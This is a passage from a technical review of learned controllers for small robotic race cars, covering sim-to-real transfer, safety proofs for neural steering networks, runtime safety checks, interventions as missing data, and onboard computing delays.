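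| Learned on four tracks, then 15 minutes on the fifth | 9.96 | 10.44 | 10.99 | 0.20 |
| Learned on the fifth track only, about 50 minutes | 9.94 | 10.62 | 11.74 | 0.43 |
| MAP | 10.75 | 10.97 | 11.12 | 0.09 |
| MPC | 11.29 | 11.50 | 11.68 | 0.10 |
| Learned from stored driving data, then 15 minutes on the fifth | 10.80 | 12.13 | 14.06 | 1.20 |

The best learned method was 5% faster than MAP on average, and its slowest lap was about as fast as MAP's average lap, but its lap times varied about twice as much as MAP's. The classical controllers had a tyre model fitted to the new floor but only basic tuning, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the lead. The paper does not report how often each controller crashed on the physical track, so its results cover speed and cannot be used to compare safety.

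A simulation-trained network showed its largest advantage over a classical method in overtaking. Steiner and colleagues' agent succeeded in 87% of its physical attempts, compared with 44% for the classical method, Follow the Gap. The agent had trained only against Follow the Gap but also overtook two learned opponents. All the methods did better against learned opponents, which helped to avoid collisions while being overtaken, so the success rates partly reflect the opponent's driving. Follow the Gap is also a fairly weak comparison because it was not designed to plan overtaking.

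Race results favour classical methods, though few details are available. Steiner and colleagues report that Follow the Gap won the F1TENTH competition in 2018, and that a team using a rule-based system for choosing when to overtake has since won several. TinyLidarNet, a learned end-to-end controller, came third in the 12th F1TENTH Grand Prix. Neither the rule-based team nor the TinyLidarNet team has published how often its overtaking attempts succeed. Race results are hard to interpret without such figures, because a team may place well partly because of faster hardware or rivals' crashes.

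### Predicting physical performance with a second simulator

A controller's score in a second simulator might predict its driving on the real car better than its score in the simulator where it was trained. Buitenweg (2025) tested this in *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, with 20 networks trained in CARLA, a detailed city simulator. The speed was constant, and each network steered from colour images, greyscale images or images in which software had labelled the road and its markings. Buitenweg ran the networks in Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator built to look like a Duckietown track, and then gave each one ten trials on a real Duckiebot.

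CARLA scores were almost useless for choosing between the networks. All eight colour networks completed every lap in CARLA, but on the robot they completed between 0% and 80% of laps. For these networks, completion rates in Gym-Duckietown differed from those on the robot by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 66 for CARLA. Gym-Duckietown, the simpler simulator, probably did better because it resembled the place where the robot drove, which seems to have mattered more than detailed graphics.

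Buitenweg also calculated the correlation between completion rates in Gym-Duckietown and on the robot. It was 0.80 for colour images, 0.41 for greyscale and 0.89 for labelled images, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The 0.89 is the least informative because it comes from four networks, three of which completed five of their ten physical trials and one of which completed six. A different result in a single trial could have changed it completely. The 0.80 depends heavily on one network that did well in both settings. The correlation among the other seven is about 0.53.

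Two of the greyscale networks ranked in the opposite order in simulation and on the robot. The one trained in Gym-Duckietown completed 84% of its laps there but only one of ten on the robot. The other, trained in CARLA, completed 23% in Gym-Duckietown and five of ten on the robot. Results in a simulator can therefore be a poor guide to how networks trained in it will drive on the robot, even if they are a fairly good guide for other networks.

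The thesis is less useful as a test of domain randomisation, because the networks trained with varied weather in CARLA also trained for twice as many steps, and the results differed between the two network designs. With cropped colour images and varied weather, completion on the physical car rose from 30% to 80% for the smaller design but fell from 50% to 40% for the larger one.

Buitenweg concludes that the second simulator cannot replace physical trials, and Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* repeats this conclusion. The simulator can still reveal some faults early. One network had trouble with right turns both in Gym-Duckietown and on the robot, so a developer could have corrected the fault before the robot left its lane.

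## Safety proofs and runtime safety checks tried on the car

A second simulator still tests one drive at a time, so a controller may pass every simulated lap and yet fail from an untested starting position a few millimetres away. A safety proof covers every starting position in a range. A program calculates everywhere the car could go from those positions and checks that none of these places is too close to a wall. The proof holds provided that the program's equations describe the real car and its sensors.

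### What a closed-loop proof computes

Some proofs cover only the network, showing, for example, that a small change in its input cannot change the steering by much. A closed-loop proof also covers the car's motion. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, attempted closed-loop proofs for networks steering an F1TENTH car through a hallway with a right-angled bend. Each network received a reduced LiDAR scan and output a steering angle ten times a second, at constant throttle.

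The car's motion comes from a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. With the constants that the team found for its car, the model is

- d*x*/d*t* = *v* cos *θ*
- d*y*/d*t* = *v* sin *θ*
- d*θ*/d*t* = *v* tan *δ* / 0.45
- d*v*/d*t* = 1.633 (0.2(*u* − 4) − *v*)

where *x* and *y* give the car's position, *θ* is its heading, *v* its speed, *δ* the steering angle and *u* the throttle. The 0.45 is the distance between the axles in metres. The throttle was fixed at 16, so the speed approaches 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 metres a second. At that speed and the full steering angle of 15 degrees, the car needs about 1.1 seconds, or 11 decisions, to get round a right angle.

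"Kinematic" means the model leaves out forces, so the modelled car never slides. Ivanov and colleagues consider this accurate enough below 5 metres a second. They also left out the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre of mass moves, because most verification programs cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. The formula gives an angle of 7.6 degrees at full steering, but the team saw no significant loss of accuracy without it.

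The LiDAR model is plain geometry. A ray that hits a wall reads

*r* = *d* / cos *φ*

where *d* is the shortest distance from the car to that wall and *φ* is the angle between the ray and the shortest line. Readings stop at 5 m, because the team found its LiDAR unreliable beyond that. In the middle of the 1.5 m hallway, a ray pointing straight at the side wall reads 75 cm, and turning the car by one degree changes this by about a tenth of a millimetre. A ray at 80 degrees reads 4.32 m, and one more degree makes it 4.79 m. A tiny uncertainty about the car's heading therefore becomes a large uncertainty about what the network receives.

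The proof starts from a 20 cm range of positions in the middle of the hallway and follows, step by step, every position the car could reach. Nobody can compute the exact set of these positions for such a system, so the program computes a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set stays clear of the walls, so does the car in the model. If it touches the forbidden zone, the result is inconclusive, because the contact may come from the extra margin. To keep the margin small, Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into 0.5 cm pieces and treated each one separately. Where that failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm pieces.

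The property to be proved is that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the first 7 seconds, which is long enough for it to take the bend and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway.

### How large a system the proofs could handle

The team trained twelve networks, each taking 21 LiDAR rays as input, using two reinforcement-learning methods, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG. They proved the property for ten of the twelve. The average times in the paper imply that one proof took about 53 to 466 hours of total computing time, although an 80-core machine could work on many pieces in parallel.

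The networks accounted for only 8% to 20% of this time. Most of the rest was spent analyzing the car and its LiDAR. Near the corner, the program often cannot determine which wall a LiDAR ray would hit, so it has to analyze each possibility separately. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

With 41 rays, the team obtained only an incomplete proof, for one small network. Two of the proof's 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours, when the team stopped them, so 4 mm of the starting range remains unproven. No attempt with 61 rays succeeded. The car's LiDAR produces 1,081 rays, so even the 41-ray proof used less than 4% of them.

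Ivanov and colleagues also rewarded gentle steering, partly because smooth networks are easier to verify, and avoided convolutional layers because the verification programs could not handle them. A laboratory that wants a safety proof may therefore need a different controller from the one it would choose for driving alone.

### The same networks on the car

The team then tested each network on the car in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Each network drove ten seven-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway as it was. The table gives the number of safe runs out of ten. The first version of the paper, *Case Study* by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), reported proofs for only seven of the networks, so the table shows both versions.

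| Network | Proved in 2019 version | Pieces used in 2020 version | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | Yes | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 2 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64, no. 3 | No | No proof | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 1 | No | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 2 | No | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128, no. 3 | No | No proof | 9 | 0 |
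| TD3, 64, no. 1 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64, no. 2 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64, no. 3 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 1 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128, no. 2 | Yes | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 (9 in 2019) |
| TD3, 128, no. 3 | No | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The 2019 version reports 76 safe runs with them uncovered, and the 2020 version reports 72. The difference comes entirely from one network, whose count of safe runs changed from nine to five. A follow-up paper co-written by Ivanov and Pappas also gives nine.

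One network with proofs in both versions completed none of its ten uncovered runs, and another completed only two. Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the covered runs that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance", but sorting the runs by whether the network had a proof gives a different impression.

| Runs | Safe, with proof (2019) | Safe, no proof (2019) | Safe, with proof (2020) | Safe, no proof (2020) |
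|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces covered | 64 of 70 | 45 of 50 | 90 of 100 | 19 of 20 |
| Surfaces uncovered | 47 of 70 | 29 of 50 | 64 of 100 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the networks without proofs were as safe as the verified ones: 90% against 91% by the 2019 count, and 95% against 90% by the 2020 count. A correlation between verification and safety would require the verified networks to do better. The covered runs do support the more modest claim that the model described the covered hallway well enough for most verified networks to drive safely there, but the unverified networks benefited just as much.

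With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks did better than the comparison group in both versions. But in the 2020 count, that group was two networks, one safe in eight runs and the other in none, so the 40% average doesn't reflect how either network performed.

A network's "unverified" status is a poor indicator of risk. Three networks that were unverified in the first version of the paper had proofs in the second because the program had succeeded in analysing them. Their physical results were the same in both versions.

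Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that the size of the pieces indicates how robust a network is, since a network that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to its input. In the 2020 count, networks proved with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, and those that needed 0.2 cm pieces in 12 of 30. But the training method explains this difference at least as well as the difficulty of the proof does. All six TD3 networks needed only 0.5 cm pieces and drove well. The one DDPG network proved with 0.5 cm pieces was safe in only two of ten runs, which was worse than two of the three DDPG networks that needed smaller pieces.

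The physical test was also less strict than the property in the proof. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, even if it passed within 5 cm of one, whereas the proved property requires the car to stay at least 30 cm away. Some of the 109 safe runs may have come closer than that. Counting them would require the car's measured distance from the walls in every run.

### Why the car can crash without refuting the proof

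The proof shows that the car keeps its distance if it moves as the bicycle model describes and every LiDAR ray returns the distance in the formula. The crashes do not contradict the proof, because the real LiDAR did not meet the second condition.

When a laser pulse hits a shiny surface, it may bounce away and never return to the sensor. The LiDAR then reports its maximum range, as if nothing were there. A network that has learned to steer towards open space may respond to a shiny wall as it would to a corridor. The proof covers every scan that the geometry can produce from positions in the reachable set, but plain walls can't produce a scan in which a wall appears to have a 5 m hole. The program therefore never checked how the network would respond to such a scan.

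When the car stood still at a known position, more than 90% of the LiDAR rays that returned were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. The team attributes the larger errors mostly to uncertainty about the car's heading. The proof does not cover even a 5 cm error, because the formula has no error term, but the networks evidently tolerated such errors. Covering the shiny surfaces prevented most of the crashes, and the remaining ones also followed LiDAR faults.

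Ivanov and colleagues then added the fault to their simulator by removing five random rays near the bend. Four networks tested this way drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the uncovered track, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The order matches, which makes missing rays a convincing explanation, but the team chose the fault pattern after seeing the crashes. They could not train a network that tolerated the fault, even by adding noise to the measurements during training. A missing ray can change a reading by several metres, far more than ordinary sensor noise.

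### Learning the LiDAR's faults from recorded runs

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to bring the reflections into the proof. They kept the geometric model of the hallway and added a network that learned, from 115 of the recorded physical runs, which rays fail at which positions. The procedure has four steps:

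1. Estimate where the car was at each moment of each recorded run, since the recordings contained only LiDAR scans.
2. Compare each real scan with the scan the geometry predicts for that position, and mark every ray that differs by more than a threshold.
3. Train the network to predict the marks, and set each ray it flags to the maximum range.
4. Train a second network, a denoiser, to turn a faulty scan back into a clean one before it reaches the controller.

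The team trained on all 115 runs and kept none back for testing. They argue that simulated drives can partly serve as a test, because the simulated car visits slightly different positions. They ran the twelve controllers in simulation with the learned faults and without the denoiser, and compared the share of safe runs with the physical results.

The main part of the paper shows four controllers for which the fault model used in the later proof predicts the share of safe runs fairly closely: 88% against a real 80%, 92% against 90%, 98% against 90%, and 29% against 0%. Across all twelve controllers, listed in the appendix, the average difference is 15 percentage points. The largest is 48, for a controller that was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only four of ten physical ones. A developer relying on the fault model would have been overconfident in that controller.

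The appendix also reports that the smallest version of the model reproduced the complete pattern of faults in 61% of the scans and the largest in 100%, yet both differ from the physical results by about 14 points on average. Matching every recorded scan did not improve the model's crash predictions, perhaps because the largest version had memorised details of those particular runs. With only about ten physical runs per controller, some of the remaining difference is also due to chance.

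Waite and colleagues then proved that one controller, equipped with the denoiser, gets round the bend without crashing despite the learned faults. This controller, one of the TD3 networks, had already been safe in nine of ten uncovered runs without a denoiser. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which averaged about three hours each. Run one after another, they would have taken 2.8 years, compared with under four days for the same network's original proof. The new proof assumes that the car starts at a fixed distance from the bend and points exactly along the hallway, with only its sideways position uncertain.

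This guarantee is better than the original because it includes the kind of fault that caused crashes. It is still conditional on the fault model, which produces one result for each position and scan, so the proof does not cover a surface that reflects a ray away on one run and returns it on the next. The team did not test the car with the denoiser and lists a physical experiment as future work.

### Verification tools in 2025

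Later work on the small car still uses only part of the full scan. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a 21-ray scan and a network with two layers of 128 neurons, the same size as the larger networks of 2020. It replaces continuous motion with a grid on which the car moves one position at a time, and splits the track into scenarios such as a left turn. It models the network's mistakes as probabilities, which suits real sensors better than assuming that the sensors never err.

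*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (December 2025) still uses 21 rays and a car that cannot slide, but its driving software is more advanced. A convolutional network, whose layers the tools could not handle in 2020, estimates the car's heading and distance from a planned path. A particle filter, which tracks many guesses about the car's position at once, corrects the estimate.

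Conformal prediction, the method in the title, uses recorded errors to calculate a bound that future errors will stay below with a chosen probability. It does not require a program to trace every calculation inside the network, but the guarantee is statistical and depends on the recorded errors being representative. A bound calculated from errors recorded in a hallway with covered surfaces might not hold in a hallway with uncovered ones.

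A monitoring program could instead watch for such changes while the car drives. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests one of the DDPG controllers from the original study in simulation, using scans with three or five rays missing or with random noise added. A monitor is meant to detect when the car's safety is at risk because its inputs no longer resemble those the controller was trained for. It doesn't need a list of every fault in advance, but it must warn early enough for something else to take over.

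### Braking on time to collision

Automatic emergency braking is the simplest check that can act during driving, and it needs no knowledge of the network. For each LiDAR ray, the time to collision is

TTC = *r* / (*v* cos *φ*)

where *r* is the reading, *v* is the speed and *φ* is now the angle between the ray and the direction of travel. The formula applies to rays that point forwards at obstacles standing still. The car brakes when the smallest value falls below a threshold. For a wall alongside the car, cos *φ* is close to zero and the time is very long, so the car can drive next to a wall without braking.

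The threshold has to leave enough time to stop. If the brakes respond after a delay *τ* and then slow the car at a constant rate *a*, the stopping distance is *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*. Dividing by the speed gives the smallest safe threshold:

*τ* + *v*/2*a*

Suppose the delay is 0.1 seconds, the car brakes at 4 metres a second squared, and the threshold is 0.5 seconds. At 2 metres a second, the car starts to respond 1 m from the wall and stops after 0.7 m. At 6 metres a second, it starts to respond 3 m from the wall but needs 5.1 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4 metres a second. A threshold that worked in every slow test can fail at racing speed. A floor with less grip has the same effect because it lowers the braking deceleration, *a*.

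Emergency braking also assumes that the car will continue in its present direction. In a bend, it may stop the car for a wall that the controller was about to steer away from. It also relies on the same LiDAR as the controller. At 2.4 metres per second, a reflected ray that reads 5 metres gives a time to collision of about 2 seconds, even if the wall is only half a metre away. The brake has one advantage over the networks in the hallway study, because it can use all 1,081 rays and needs only one of the forward rays to return correctly.

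### Computing reachable positions while driving

Real-time reachability takes steering into account. It recomputes the reachable set every control cycle, starting from the car's current position and extending only a short way ahead. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) examines this as a way to assure the safety of vehicles with learned components. The network can be any size because the program uses only the network's output command.

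In one version for the F1TENTH car, the program uses a chain of boxes to enclose everywhere the car could go in the next second if it holds its current command. If no box touches a wall or an obstacle, the learned controller stays in control. Otherwise, the program repeats the calculation with smaller time steps, in case the boxes touched something only because they were too large. If a box still touches something, a classical controller that steers towards gaps takes over. This is a simplex architecture, in which a switch chooses between an untrusted controller and a trusted one.

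Physical trials of this version had no collisions in 80 runs at 0.5 and 1 metre per second on a track without obstacles. In 1,440 simulated runs, half of them with traffic cones on the track, the cars collided 93 times. More than half of those collisions occurred at 1.5 metres per second, a speed the physical trials did not include.

The learned controller was not always driving during the tests on the physical car, which makes the seemingly excellent results less impressive. The table shows the share of time it was in control at one metre a second, without obstacles.

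| Learned controller | In charge, simulation | In charge, car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network trained by imitation | 79% | 10% |
| Small network trained by imitation | 95% | 16% |
| Small network trained with SAC | 11% | 11% |
| Linear controller trained by random search | 50% | 22% |

On the car, the classical controller, a gap-following program, drove at least three quarters of the time. The 80 runs are therefore mainly evidence about how that program performs on a small track, and they provide little evidence about whether any of the learned controllers would have crashed.

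Part of the drop comes from the width of the track rather than the quality of the networks. Most of the real track was less than 1 m wide, while the simulated one was at least 2 m wide throughout. A car that holds its steering for one second at 1 m/s travels a metre, and on a narrow track that path often ends in a wall, even when the controller was about to turn. Letting the program predict the controller's next commands would make the check less strict, but this requires a model of the sensors, which for a camera means predicting images.

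The guarantee holds only if the car correctly locates itself and the obstacles, the bicycle model predicts the car's motion, and the calculation finishes in time. On the car's Jetson TX2 computer, the check missed fewer than 2% of its deadlines, although the learned controllers ran on a separate machine. Nobody had proved anything about the classical controller, which might take over when the car is already in a position from which no steering can avoid a crash.

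*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) does most of the safety computation in advance. It trains a network to estimate, from seven numbers describing an F1TENTH car's state, whether the car can still avoid the curbs. A safety filter then changes the controller's command only when it might be unsafe, and as little as possible. With the filter, the car completed a lap without a collision. Learning the estimate beforehand saves time on the car but brings back the original difficulty of relying on a network that may be wrong.

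### A supervisor for a controller that is still learning

A controller that starts with random steering needs the most protection. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained an F1TENTH car from scratch on a real track, with a supervisor that overrode dangerous commands. They considered an earlier method based on real-time reachability too demanding for the car's computer, so their supervisor uses a table computed beforehand to check whether a command is safe.

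They divided the map into squares of 2.5 cm and the car's heading into 41 directions, and allowed nine steering angles. The table, called a viability kernel, starts with every position on the track, *K*⁰. Each round then keeps only the states from which at least one steering angle leads to another state still in the table:

*K*ⁱ⁺¹ = {*x* in *K*ⁱ : *F*(*x*) ∩ *K*ⁱ is not empty}

where *F*(*x*) is the set of states the car can reach from *x* in one step. The first rounds remove states right next to a wall and pointing at it. Later rounds remove those from which the car can still move but can no longer avoid ending up there. When nothing more drops out, every remaining state has a safe next step, and so does the state after it.

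During training, the supervisor predicts where the network's command would take the car. If that state is in the table, the car carries out the command. Otherwise, a classical method called pure pursuit steers the car towards the centre line, and the network receives a penalty of −1, which is its only feedback.

The car trained for two laps at 2 metres a second, making about 800 decisions and stopping after every 20 to update the network. Training took about ten minutes in all, and the car did not crash. At first the supervisor overrode nearly every command, but by the end it rarely intervened. The researchers then switched the supervisor off and compared the network with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in simulation without a supervisor.

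| On the real car | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven, training track | 65.68 m | 61.6 m |
| Lap time, training track | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Average steering angle, training track | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
| Distance driven, new track | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |
| Lap time, new track | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Average steering angle, new track | 0.31 rad | 0.09 rad |

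The supervised network drove more smoothly on both tracks, but its lap time of 10.1 seconds on the new track probably exaggerates its advantage. The paper gives a constant speed of 1.5 metres a second there, and at that speed, 17.3 metres would take 11.5 seconds.

Evans and colleagues conclude that training on the car bypasses the sim-to-real gap. But the two networks they compared also differed in their rewards and in whether they had a supervisor. When both kinds of network trained and drove in simulation, where there was no gap, the supervised ones were faster on all four tracks, and on one track they completed 95% of their laps, compared with 70% for the others. Measuring how much training on the car contributed would require training a network with the supervisor in simulation and then driving it on the car.

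The same 95% shows the limit of the safety claim. The car did not crash during training, but the supervisor was on then. With the supervisor off, nothing prevents the network from leaving the track, and the paper does not report how many physical test laps were run or what share ended in a crash.

Even during training, the protection is incomplete. The table guarantees that some steering angle is safe, but the car steers at the angle that pure pursuit computes, and the paper describes no check of that angle against the table. The supervisor also needs a map, a constant speed and a good estimate of the car's position. That estimate comes largely from the LiDAR, so shiny walls could cause errors in both the supervisor and the network.

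### Stops and overrides as missing data

When the supervisor overrides the network and steers the car away from a wall, nobody can observe whether the network would have recovered by itself. The same is true when a person catches the car, switches it off or takes over by remote control. These interventions happen mostly when a crash seems likely, so leaving them out of the record removes the worst moments.

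Suppose a team attempts 100 laps. The car completes 86 and crashes in two, and a person stops it in the other 12. If the team discards the stopped laps, it will report two crashes in 88 laps, or 2.3%. If every stop prevented a crash, the controller alone would have crashed in 14% of the laps. Some of the stops were probably unnecessary, so the controller's own crash rate is between 2% and 14%, and the completed laps don't narrow that range.

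Evans and colleagues avoid much of the problem by recording each override as a failure. Their training curve shows the number of interventions, so a score of −20 over 20 decisions means that the supervisor overrode all of them, and 0 means that it overrode none. Siegert and colleagues penalize each human stop, which has the same effect in training, but a reader can judge the controller only if the paper also gives the number of stops.

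The hallway study shows the value of letting failures happen. Ivanov and colleagues recorded a run as unsafe when the car hit a wall, and found that networks with safety proofs could crash in ten runs out of ten. If someone had grabbed the car each time it turned towards a shiny surface and restarted the run, the published tables might have shown only safe runs.

If letting the car crash would cost too much, researchers can recover part of the missing information by logging each intervention. The log should include the car's position and speed, the controller's command, and who or what took over. Researchers can then calculate whether the car could still have stopped or turned in time. They can also report how much of the distance the learned controller drove, since it may have driven only ten of the 100 laps a car completes under supervision.

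## Onboard computing, delay and battery power

In the trials of real-time reachability, the safety check ran on the car's own computer, but the learned controllers ran on a separate machine. Other teams divide the work in similar ways, because a computer small enough for the car is far slower than a workstation. Running everything on the car may require a smaller network, coarser images or fewer decisions a second, while moving the network to a workstation adds delay because images and commands have to be sent back and forth. Either way, the trial tests the network and computer together, and the same network might drive differently on another computer.

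### How far the car travels before it reacts

A car moving at speed *v* travels a distance *vτ* during a delay *τ*. At 1.4 metres a second, the top speed of the DonkeyCar in the 2021 study, the car travels 7 cm during a delay of 50 milliseconds (ms), about a quarter of the 26 cm from the centre of its track to the edge. At 5 metres a second, which the fastest F1TENTH cars exceed, a car travels 25 cm in the same time.

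The car covers this distance forwards, however, and it leaves the track sideways. Suppose it reaches a bend of radius *R* with its wheels straight and starts to steer late. By then it has drifted from the planned path by about

(*vτ*)² / 2*R*

A car's drift on a bend grows roughly with the square of the delay. At 1.4 m/s on a bend with a radius of 1 m, a delay of 50 ms causes a drift of 2.5 mm, while a delay of 500 ms causes a drift of more than 20 cm, nearly enough to put the car off the track.

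A rare long delay can matter more than the average delay. If 99 control cycles have a delay of 50 ms and one has a delay of 500 ms, the average is only 54.5 ms. The slow cycle could still end the lap if it comes at the start of a bend, though it might have no effect on a straight.

With a steady delay, the controller steers based on where the car was, so it keeps correcting after the car has returned to its line, and the car may overshoot and weave. The control rate adds further delay because the car can't react to a change until the camera takes its next image. If the camera takes an image every 100 ms and the car needs 50 ms to process it, the car reacts between 50 and 150 ms after the change happens.

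### A full-size car's network on a Raspberry Pi

In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) put NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network, which had driven a full-size car on public roads, on a 1:24 toy car. The whole vehicle cost about $70. Its Raspberry Pi 3 took 22.9 ms on average to fetch an image, prepare it and run the network, and the slowest of 1,000 cycles took 23.7 ms. The timing is regular because the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every image. At that speed the car could make about 40 decisions a second, more than the 30 that NVIDIA reported for the full-size car.

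The control rate does not include the time the camera takes to deliver an image or the time the steering motor takes to move. On DeepPicar these added about 50 ms, so the wheels responded roughly 70 ms after the camera captured the image. In an early prototype the camera and motor took up to 300 ms and the car drove worse, and a faster processor would not have helped much.

The toy car used the same network as the full-size car but had a much cruder steering controller, with only three positions: 30 degrees left, straight ahead and 30 degrees right. The software rounded the precise angle from the network to the nearest of the three. DeepPicar still stayed on one of its training tracks for more than ten minutes at half throttle, until the team stopped the run, and for more than a minute at three-quarters throttle.

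A faster onboard computer may make little difference when the network is small. Zhang, Ruyle and colleagues (2026), in *TEACar*, ran three steering networks on their own car's Jetson Orin NX and on a DonkeyCar's older Jetson Nano. The networks took 1.8 to 2.8 ms on the Orin NX and 12.4 to 16.7 ms on the Nano. Both computers finished before the next camera image, which arrived every 33 ms. The Nano added at most 14 ms of delay, in which a car moving at 1.4 metres a second travels 2 cm. These are average times for the network alone, and *TEACar* did not compare how well the two cars drove.

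### Competition for memory

DeepPicar's cycle takes 22.9 ms only when the network has all four of the processor's cores to itself. On one core, a cycle took 46.3 ms. When Bechtel and colleagues ran a copy of the network on each of the four cores, each copy became about 24% slower. When they ran one copy on one core and programs that constantly wrote to memory on the other three, the network took up to 11.6 times as long. At the slowest, each cycle would last about half a second, during which a car at 1.4 metres a second travels 75 cm.

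The network slowed down even though it had its own core, because all four cores share one connection to the main memory. Its 250,000 weights take up about 1 MB in the usual 32-bit format, twice the size of the processor's shared cache (a small, fast memory). The processor therefore probably had to fetch many of the weights again for every image, and wait while other programs used the connection. Limiting how fast the other programs could use the memory helped, but reserving part of the cache for the network did not.

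Running the network on a separate graphics processor only partly protected it from slowdowns. On a Jetson TX2, the network took up to 2.3 times as long even though no other program was using the graphics processor, which shares its memory with the main processor.

Bechtel and colleagues designed the competing programs to find the worst case, and they measured the slowdown on a bench rather than on a moving car. Ordinary driving software would usually slow the network less. But it may well include programs that locate the car, plan a path and record video, so a network timed on an otherwise idle computer can appear faster than it will be on the track.

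One remedy is to add a processor. In *TinyCenterSpeed* (2025), an F1TENTH team prepared its opponent-detection network to run on a Google Coral chip plugged into the car's USB port, which leaves the main computer free for localisation and planning. This required converting the network to 8-bit integers.

### Smaller networks and coarser numbers

Quantisation converts a network's weights to lower-precision numbers. Each weight then takes up less memory, and simple processors can do the arithmetic faster, but the network's output changes slightly. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. Researchers can also design a network with fewer layers or give it smaller images.

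*DeepPicarMicro* (Bechtel, Weng and Yun, 2022) needed all of these except pruning to run a network on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a microcontroller with 264 KB of working memory. Quantising the DAVE-2 design to 8 bits lowered its offline accuracy only slightly, from 87.6% to 86.9%. Accuracy here is the share of recorded images for which the network chose the same direction as the driver (left, straight or right). But the network took three seconds to process each image. Replacing its convolutional layers with a kind that needs less computation cut this to about half a second, still far more than the 133 ms between camera images.

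The team then searched for smaller designs that would finish in time. They replaced the 200 by 66 colour images with 68 by 68 grey ones, which contain less than an eighth as many values. They trained 349 networks and chose 16, with varying accuracy and delay, to drive ten laps each on a real track. Grouping the published results by accuracy and delay gives this picture:

| Offline accuracy | Time to process an image | Networks | Laps without a crash |
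|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 37 to 85 ms | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Above 80% | 107 to 122 ms | 3 | 11 of 30 |
| Below 80% | 37 to 111 ms | 9 | 3 of 90 |

Accuracy mattered most, since almost no network below 80% could complete a lap. This supports using offline tests to discard networks that are too inaccurate to complete a lap. Among the accurate networks, the fast ones completed laps about twice as often as the slow ones. All of them made 7.5 decisions a second, but the fast networks' commands reached the wheels sooner after each image.

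The processing times are estimates based on the number of multiplications in each network. The slow networks were also slightly less accurate on average, so the team separated the effect of delay from that of accuracy by adding delays to trained networks in a simulator. The two most accurate networks drove for the full five minutes with up to 60 ms of added delay, but at 80 ms they crashed after 93 and 59 seconds on average.

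Compressing a model can speed up or slow down its responses. *Before Parc Fermé* (2026) reports tests of pruned language models on a robotic car's Jetson AGX Orin. These models produce text piece by piece, so their response time depends on both the length of the answer and the speed of the network. Pruning one model by 45% reduced its memory from 2.07 to 1.51 GB and raised its speed from 45 to 58 pieces of text a second. But pruning another by 20% doubled its response time, from about 4.1 to 8.2 seconds, apparently because it wrote longer answers. Pruning only the first model, by 20%, gave the best configuration for speed, which cut the total delay by 19.5% with a 0.8% loss in task performance.

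Even the shorter delay of 4.1 seconds is too long for steering. At 1.4 metres a second, a car travels nearly 6 metres in that time, so a faster controller has to drive while the language model runs.

### Controllers that are too slow for the car

Many simulators hide computing delay because simulated time can stop while the controller computes. If the simulator waits for each command before taking the next step, a controller drives equally well whether it needs 100 ms to compute a command or no time at all. The simulations in *MIND-Stack* (2025) advanced in fixed steps of 10 ms on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, while the real F1TENTH car had a Jetson Orin Nano in a mode limited to 15 watts.

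In *FPGA Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car*, Paluch, Bolli and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate model predictive control (MPC), using 80 minutes of simulated driving. To run the network on the car, they put it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged for a particular calculation. They used 16-bit numbers and pruned about 80% of the weights to make it fit. They compared the network and MPC with pure pursuit, a simple method that steers towards a point ahead on the path.

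| Controller | Lap time in simulation (s) | Lap time on the car (s) | Average distance from path in simulation (m) | Average distance from path on the car (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 15.8 | No completed lap | 0.05 | No completed lap |
| Network imitating MPC | 17.5 | 20.0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Pure pursuit | 23.1 | 24.4 | 0.19 | 0.45 |

The fastest controller in simulation could not complete a lap on the car. It computed 50 commands a second in simulation but at most ten on the car's Jetson TX2, and only by using all the processing power that the car needed to work out its position. The ranking reversal clearly came from limited onboard computing and had little to do with tyres or sensors.

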